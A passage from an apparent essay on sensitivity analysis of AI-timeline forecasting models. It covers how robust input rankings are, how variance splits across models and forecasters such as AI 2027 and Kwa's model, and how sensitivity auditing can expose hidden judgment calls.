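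If the ranking stays the same when the input distributions change slightly, the analyst can trust it despite small errors in those distributions, but the order of any two inputs that change places is unsettled. An input with an index near zero is safe to ignore only if its index stays near zero. Hart and Gremaud applied this test to a simple model of atmospheric convection with six inputs. Two inputs were clearly the most influential, though their order was uncertain, and the index of another input stayed close to zero throughout.

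The test can also make a ranking look robust when it has barely been tested. In a second version of the convection example, one input had a skewed distribution and the regression tree never split along it, so the method could try only tiny changes to the input distribution. Hart and Gremaud had to redesign the boxes. Like ordinary reweighting, their method uses existing runs and searches only near the original distribution, so it would not have found the collapse in compute growth in the table above.

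Such errors are a serious concern for AI forecasts because many of the ranges are one person's judgment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that only some of its input values have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kwa built and wrote up his model in about 15 hours. He notes that another researcher, David Rein, would start the range for the slowness of automation at 2.1 instead of 1.5, which would make the range 22% narrower. Since a driver's contribution grows roughly with the square of its range's width, that change would cut the contribution of one of Kwa's two leading inputs by about 40%.

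### Ranking across models and forecasters

One remedy is to make the choice of model an input and draw it at random along with the others. The AI 2027 model provides a simple case. Its two main forecasters disagreed about the horizon that a superhuman coder needs: Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months of work and Lifland at ten years. Starting from 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and no help from AI, these are the waits in months:

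| Curve | 1.5-month requirement | 10-year requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling 10% faster | 29 | 37 |

If an analyst uses only one of the curves, the required horizon explains all of the variance. If both curves and both required horizons are equally likely, the choice of curve explains 61% of the variance, the required horizon 29% and their interaction 10%.

The analysis needs a probability for each curve, but no data supply these probabilities. If the accelerating curve has only a 10% chance, its share of the variance drops to 25% and the requirement's share rises to 71%. The analysis also covers only models that somebody has already built.

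An analyst can avoid these probabilities by giving several models the same input ranges, as Gillingham and colleagues did, and checking whether the same driver ranks first in all of them. For AI forecasts, the models could share ranges for compute growth and initial software growth. Their other inputs are harder to match, since Kwa's slowness of automation has no exact counterpart in a model built on time horizons. Leaving those inputs out would simplify the comparison but remove much of what the forecasters disagree about.

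Agreement between models may also be weak evidence that they are right. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE's median inputs give AGI in 2034, only a few years later than Davidson's model with newer data. But both models base the compute requirement, the driver that matters most, on Cotra's method, so they could share an error in it.

When forecasters disagree, the analyst can report a separate ranking for each one. Mixing their views can produce a ranking that none of them holds. Take the December 2025 estimates of the horizon an Automated Coder needs, 3 years for Kokotajlo and about 125 for Lifland. Suppose each is unsure by a factor of four, so that the true requirement is equally likely to be four times lower or four times higher than his estimate. Suppose too that both think the horizon is equally likely to double every four months or every six, and that growth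 is exponential from a one-hour horizon. These are the first-order indices:

| Whose forecast | Required horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Lifland | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Both, with equal weight | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The doubling time ranks first for each forecaster alone, but the required horizon ranks first in the mixture because its uncertainty there also includes the disagreement between them. Either forecaster would narrow his own forecast most by learning the doubling time, while someone who can't decide between them should investigate the required horizon. Separate rankings are less convenient for a reader who wants one answer, and they don't reveal errors that the forecasters share.

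### Auditing the assumptions

Saltelli and colleagues have proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing, which covers how people built the model and what they use it for, as well as its inputs. The auditor looks for hidden assumptions and asks whether the stated uncertainty is too small and whether the model addresses the right question. The auditor also asks who benefits from the answer and whether the mathematics makes a judgment look more precise than it is.

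titotal's critique did some of this work. A second version of the AI 2027 model began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment, only partly guided by the curve. titotal also found that a graph the forecasters had shared in public did not come from the model. Lifland defended the use of judgment but agreed that the graph was not representative. He also said that he had tried not to tune the inputs to fit his existing beliefs, though he had probably done so to some extent.

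A Sobol index would not have exposed any of these problems, because it is calculated the same way whether a date was chosen by judgment or derived from data. An audit, however, takes a skilled outsider a long time and produces no number, and the auditor's own views can affect what looks suspicious. titotal had to work through roughly 300 lines of code for the AI 2027 model. The AI Futures Model, with 33 inputs, would take much longer to audit, which is a good reason to publish a small version like Kwa's alongside it.
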